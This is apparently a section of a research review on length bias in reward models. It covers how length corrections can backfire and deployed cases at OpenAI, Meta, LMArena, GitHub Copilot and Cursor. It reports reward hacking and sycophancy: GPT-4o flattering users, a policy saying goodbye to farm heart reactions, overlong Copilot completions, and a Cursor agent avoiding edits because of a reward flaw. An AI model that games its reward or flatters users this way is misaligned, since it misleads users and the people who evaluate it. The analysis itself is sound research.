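Correcting a reward model's length preference can succeed, shift the policy to another bias, or lower the true quality of the policy's answers. Researchers usually check the result by scoring a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from this test can distinguish the three outcomes.

The covariance formula for gentle training shows why. If a correction removes b points of reward per word, it changes the average of any feature by about

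−b × Cov(feature, length) / β

where the covariance is taken over answers from the starting policy. The same correction therefore has different effects on different policies:

| In the starting policy's answers | Effect of removing the reward for length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers ramble and contain more mistakes | Accuracy rises | Success |
| Longer answers hedge more but are equally accurate | Confidence rises, accuracy stays the same | Bias substitution |
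| Longer answers are more complete | Quality falls | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set can be identical in all three cases. Every score on the test set is then identical too, including accuracy, win rate and the correlation with length. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the answers the policy will write. The full proof constructs starting policies for each of these outcomes, and for a fourth in which quality improves while another bias grows.

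Lamparth and colleagues would instead use the corrected reward model to train a policy briefly or to pick answers by best-of-n sampling, then examine the outputs. They recommend measuring changes in true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting policies of different origins. They would also report how much the correction changed the scale of the scores, since that alters the effective strength of the KL penalty. The test can still only rule out substitution into features that someone measured. It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is easy to get for trivia questions but difficult for open-ended advice.

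They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported all of this evidence. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that policies improved, but not whether other biases had grown. The rest didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers, and none of the 30 measured confidence after training. Many of these corrections may well have worked, but the published results are also compatible with substitution.

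### Brevity without tired raters

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average pooled correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher. In three of them, this same-prompt correlation with length was further from zero than before the correction.

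The invented scores for the Paris and leaking-tap questions show how this can happen. Within each question, the score falls by 0.02 for every extra word. But a straight line through all six answers rises by about 0.019 per word, because the tap answers are longer and score higher. Subtracting that line brings the correlation between length and score across all six answers to exactly zero, but it nearly doubles the preference for brevity within each question, from 0.02 to 0.039 points per word.

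On GSM8K's math problems, the calibration had the opposite effect, and all five reward models ended up favoring longer solutions to the same problem. One possible reason is that hard problems have long solutions with low scores. The fitted curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would add a bonus for length.

Calibration had mixed effects on the chosen answers. When the researchers used the calibrated scores for best-of-n sampling, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would have counted all of these as successes.

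The calibration does not change the raters, their labels or the fitted reward model, so any preference for short answers it adds must come from the correction. A correction against length could also explain why newer reward models penalized verbose math solutions. Fein and colleagues attributed that penalty to training data curated against verbosity.

A terse policy is therefore poor evidence that raters were tired if its developer corrected for length at any stage. To check, the developer could test whether the reward model prefers shorter responses to the same prompt before and after the correction. Fatigue could explain a preference for brevity that exists before the correction, but not one that appears only afterwards. It is a more likely explanation if, before any correction, a model fitted to labels from late in the working day prefers brevity more strongly than one fitted to early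 labels.

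## Evidence from deployed assistants and public leaderboards

Commercial developers seldom publish their ranking data. Most of what they have said about their products comes from short explanations of failures, few of which describe every step from people's ratings to the policy's answers.

### OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's verbosity

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it warned that the model was often too wordy. It blamed over-optimization, citing Gao and colleagues, and a bias in its training data: "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

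These trainers included the raters who ranked the model's answers, so the company, which had access to the rankings, was attributing the verbosity to its own raters. The phrase "look more comprehensive" suggests that the raters had a length bias in the strict sense rather than a wish for more content.

But OpenAI's explanation is a single remark in a list of limitations. OpenAI gave no win rate for longer answers and no comparison of answers with the same content but different lengths, so it is unclear whether it measured the preference or inferred it. Trainers also wrote the conversations that the model first learned to imitate. If they wrote long replies, the model would have been wordy before anyone trained a reward model.

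### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

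An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 above. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer is 0.12 behind. At 30%, it is 0.04 ahead, so training favors flattery although neither reward has changed. A preference for length could arise in the same way if a new reward favored long answers and reduced the weight of one that penalized padding.

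OpenAI described its assessment as early. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't report results for a version without the thumbs reward. A user who clicks a thumb rates one answer rather than choosing between two. The case supports the general mechanism, but it involves a different trait and a different kind of feedback, so it isn't evidence about length.

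OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. It gave the update to a small number of users, and the results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, suggested that they liked it. A test like this can't reveal a flaw that leads users to give higher ratings. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

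### Love reactions in Meta AI

Meta published a more convincing experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the combination to train three policies that differed only in the weight on the Love score. Each policy then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

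| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Answers containing "bye" | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −2% |

With the largest weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye on every turn to users who hadn't finished talking. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Users tend to leave hearts when they close a conversation, so they may have been reacting to the conversation rather than the farewell. If so, this is leakage in a live product, because the reward model gave weight to a word that only accompanied what users liked. The policy's tone also became more cheerful, which probably explains more of the extra hearts than the farewells do.

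Han and colleagues describe length as especially easy to exploit and warn that training can magnify a subtle bias towards longer or shorter answers. They therefore made sure that the Love score correlated only weakly with length, and the length of answers barely changed during training. The covariance formula predicts this result, but they didn't train a comparison policy on a score that correlated strongly with length.

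Repeated farewells are also easier to notice than a few extra sentences. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit, which OpenAI traced to training incentives, grew over several generations of models before it became hard to miss. A gradual increase in length could go unnoticed for at least as long unless someone counted words.

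### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to please voters directly. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high LMArena score that came from a different, experimental version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the version's matchups and changed its policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, and LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models.

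Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions in *Feedback Forensics* using the published matchups. They gave the public version the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick which answer showed more of each trait. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, so Gemini must have judged that version more verbose in at least 98% of the pairs where it chose one. The experimental version scored almost as high for bold and italic text and for enthusiasm.

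In 10,000 English Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that voters favored verbosity with a strength of 0.16 and structured formatting with 0.17, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness. If Gemini, which labeled the answers, had identified a more verbose one in every pair, 0.16 would mean that the more verbose answer won about 58% of the time. Gemini may be better at recognizing a long answer than a correct one, so the lower figure for correctness doesn't show that voters cared less about it.

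The public version later came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop suggests that the customization worked, but the two versions differed in too many ways to tell how much of the advantage came from length. It is also unclear how Meta customized the model. Meta could have trained it against a reward model fitted to similar votes, or tried many versions and entered the one people liked best. The second approach would amount to best-of-n sampling over whole models instead of answers, and could favor long answers even if no reward model did.

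A model can rank high without giving long answers. Lambert points out in *Beyond "Just Style"* that Meta's earlier Llama 3 models did extremely well on the Arena while being more succinct than their rivals. He attributes their success partly to that style.

More recent votes show a milder preference for length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. After accounting for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, so it would win about 52% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Bold text had a slightly larger effect in their full analysis, with 11.0% higher odds.

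Adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with other benchmarks, they found no evidence that it measured capability better than the raw one. They recommend publishing both rankings together. Their results describe what voters chose and don't show that any developer trained a model on those choices.

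### Code completion and short suggestions

Code completion is the clearest product case of feedback favoring short output. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub later realized this could favor "simple and short suggestions", and began to also optimize for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep.

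A short code suggestion is more likely to be entirely right than a long one. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, and the programmer accepts only suggestions that are right throughout, a one-line suggestion is accepted 90% of the time and a seven-line suggestion 48%. The longer suggestion still supplies more usable code on average, about 3.3 lines compared with 0.9, but the acceptance rate counts every accepted suggestion equally, whatever its length.

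Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether a model trained on which code suggestions programmers accepted would prefer short code. The training data covered about 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and checked which piece the model scored highest. Ideally, the full solution would score highest.

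When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the top-scoring piece fell in the shortest fifth of possible lengths for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the scores did not favor short pieces. Mozannar and colleagues caution that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have skewed the training data. They also didn't show programmers the suggestions that the model scored highest.

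This is reasonably good evidence that human feedback can produce a brevity bias, and GitHub's account suggests that the risk was serious enough for it to change a product. However, GitHub didn't say whether its suggestions had become shorter, or by how much. Programmers also gave feedback by accepting or rejecting single suggestions rather than ranking two answers, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on their being tired. Some programmers may reject long code to avoid checking it, which would be closer to the fatigue hypothesis, but acceptance records don't show their reasons.

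Mozannar and colleagues have some evidence that a programmer's state affects acceptance. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each point, choosing from twelve states. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting their decisions from 62% to 84%. The states covered activities, such as thinking about their code, but not how tired they were. The programmers labeled their sessions afterwards, so knowing whether they had accepted a suggestion may have influenced the label.

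Copilot later had the opposite problem. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments, and GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary. GitHub called the behavior reward hacking but didn't say which part of the reward had caused it.

The code editor Cursor also learns from acceptances. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Making a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real reward also takes the suggestion's size into account, which could counteract a preference for short ones. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Cursor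 didn't report whether the suggestions became shorter.

Feedback can also teach a model to do less work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It learned this because of a flaw in how Cursor calculated the reward, which didn't penalize the agent for code it never wrote. Its editing rate fell until Cursor changed the reward, but its messages may well have become longer as it edited less.

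### Other influences on length

A developer can decide how long an assistant's answers should be. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in May 2026 that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant used about 30% fewer words than its predecessor because OpenAI had explicitly trained it to.

System prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, can change its behavior without retraining. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before it finished restoring the older version. Developers can shorten answers in the same way, so outsiders who measure the length of a product's answers can't tell how much of that length is due to the reward model.

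The choice of which trained version to release can also affect response length. Lambert describes how the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, preferred a version with better math, coding and reasoning scores to versions that did best on chat benchmarks judged by language models. Since those judges often score long answers higher, such a choice may limit length even when the reward model doesn't.

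Reinforcement learning can also lengthen output without human rankings. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes training a model to complete a single line of code. The model often wrote several lines, because the reward for a correct first line also reinforced everything after it. The researchers added a reward for the right length. Training on reasoning problems can also lengthen output if correct answers run longer.

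AI-generated labels are another source of length preference. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts compared each pair of answers, and Findeis and colleagues also had labels from GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing the experts with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have strengthened the preference, while replacing the non-experts would have made little difference.

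It is hard to establish how much current assistants depend on human rankings. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward model on experts' comparisons, and Cursor wrote that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labelers. OpenAI said in 2025 that its rewards came from a variety of sources and covered correctness and safety as well as whether users liked the answers. GitHub used a large reasoning model to grade suggestions during reinforcement learning for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, and shortened the responses partly to make them faster. People still compare answers for testing. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, for example, describes an evaluation in which physicians reviewed 3,500 responses. No major developer appears to have published what share of its training reward comes from human rankings, or how often its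 raters choose the longer answer.
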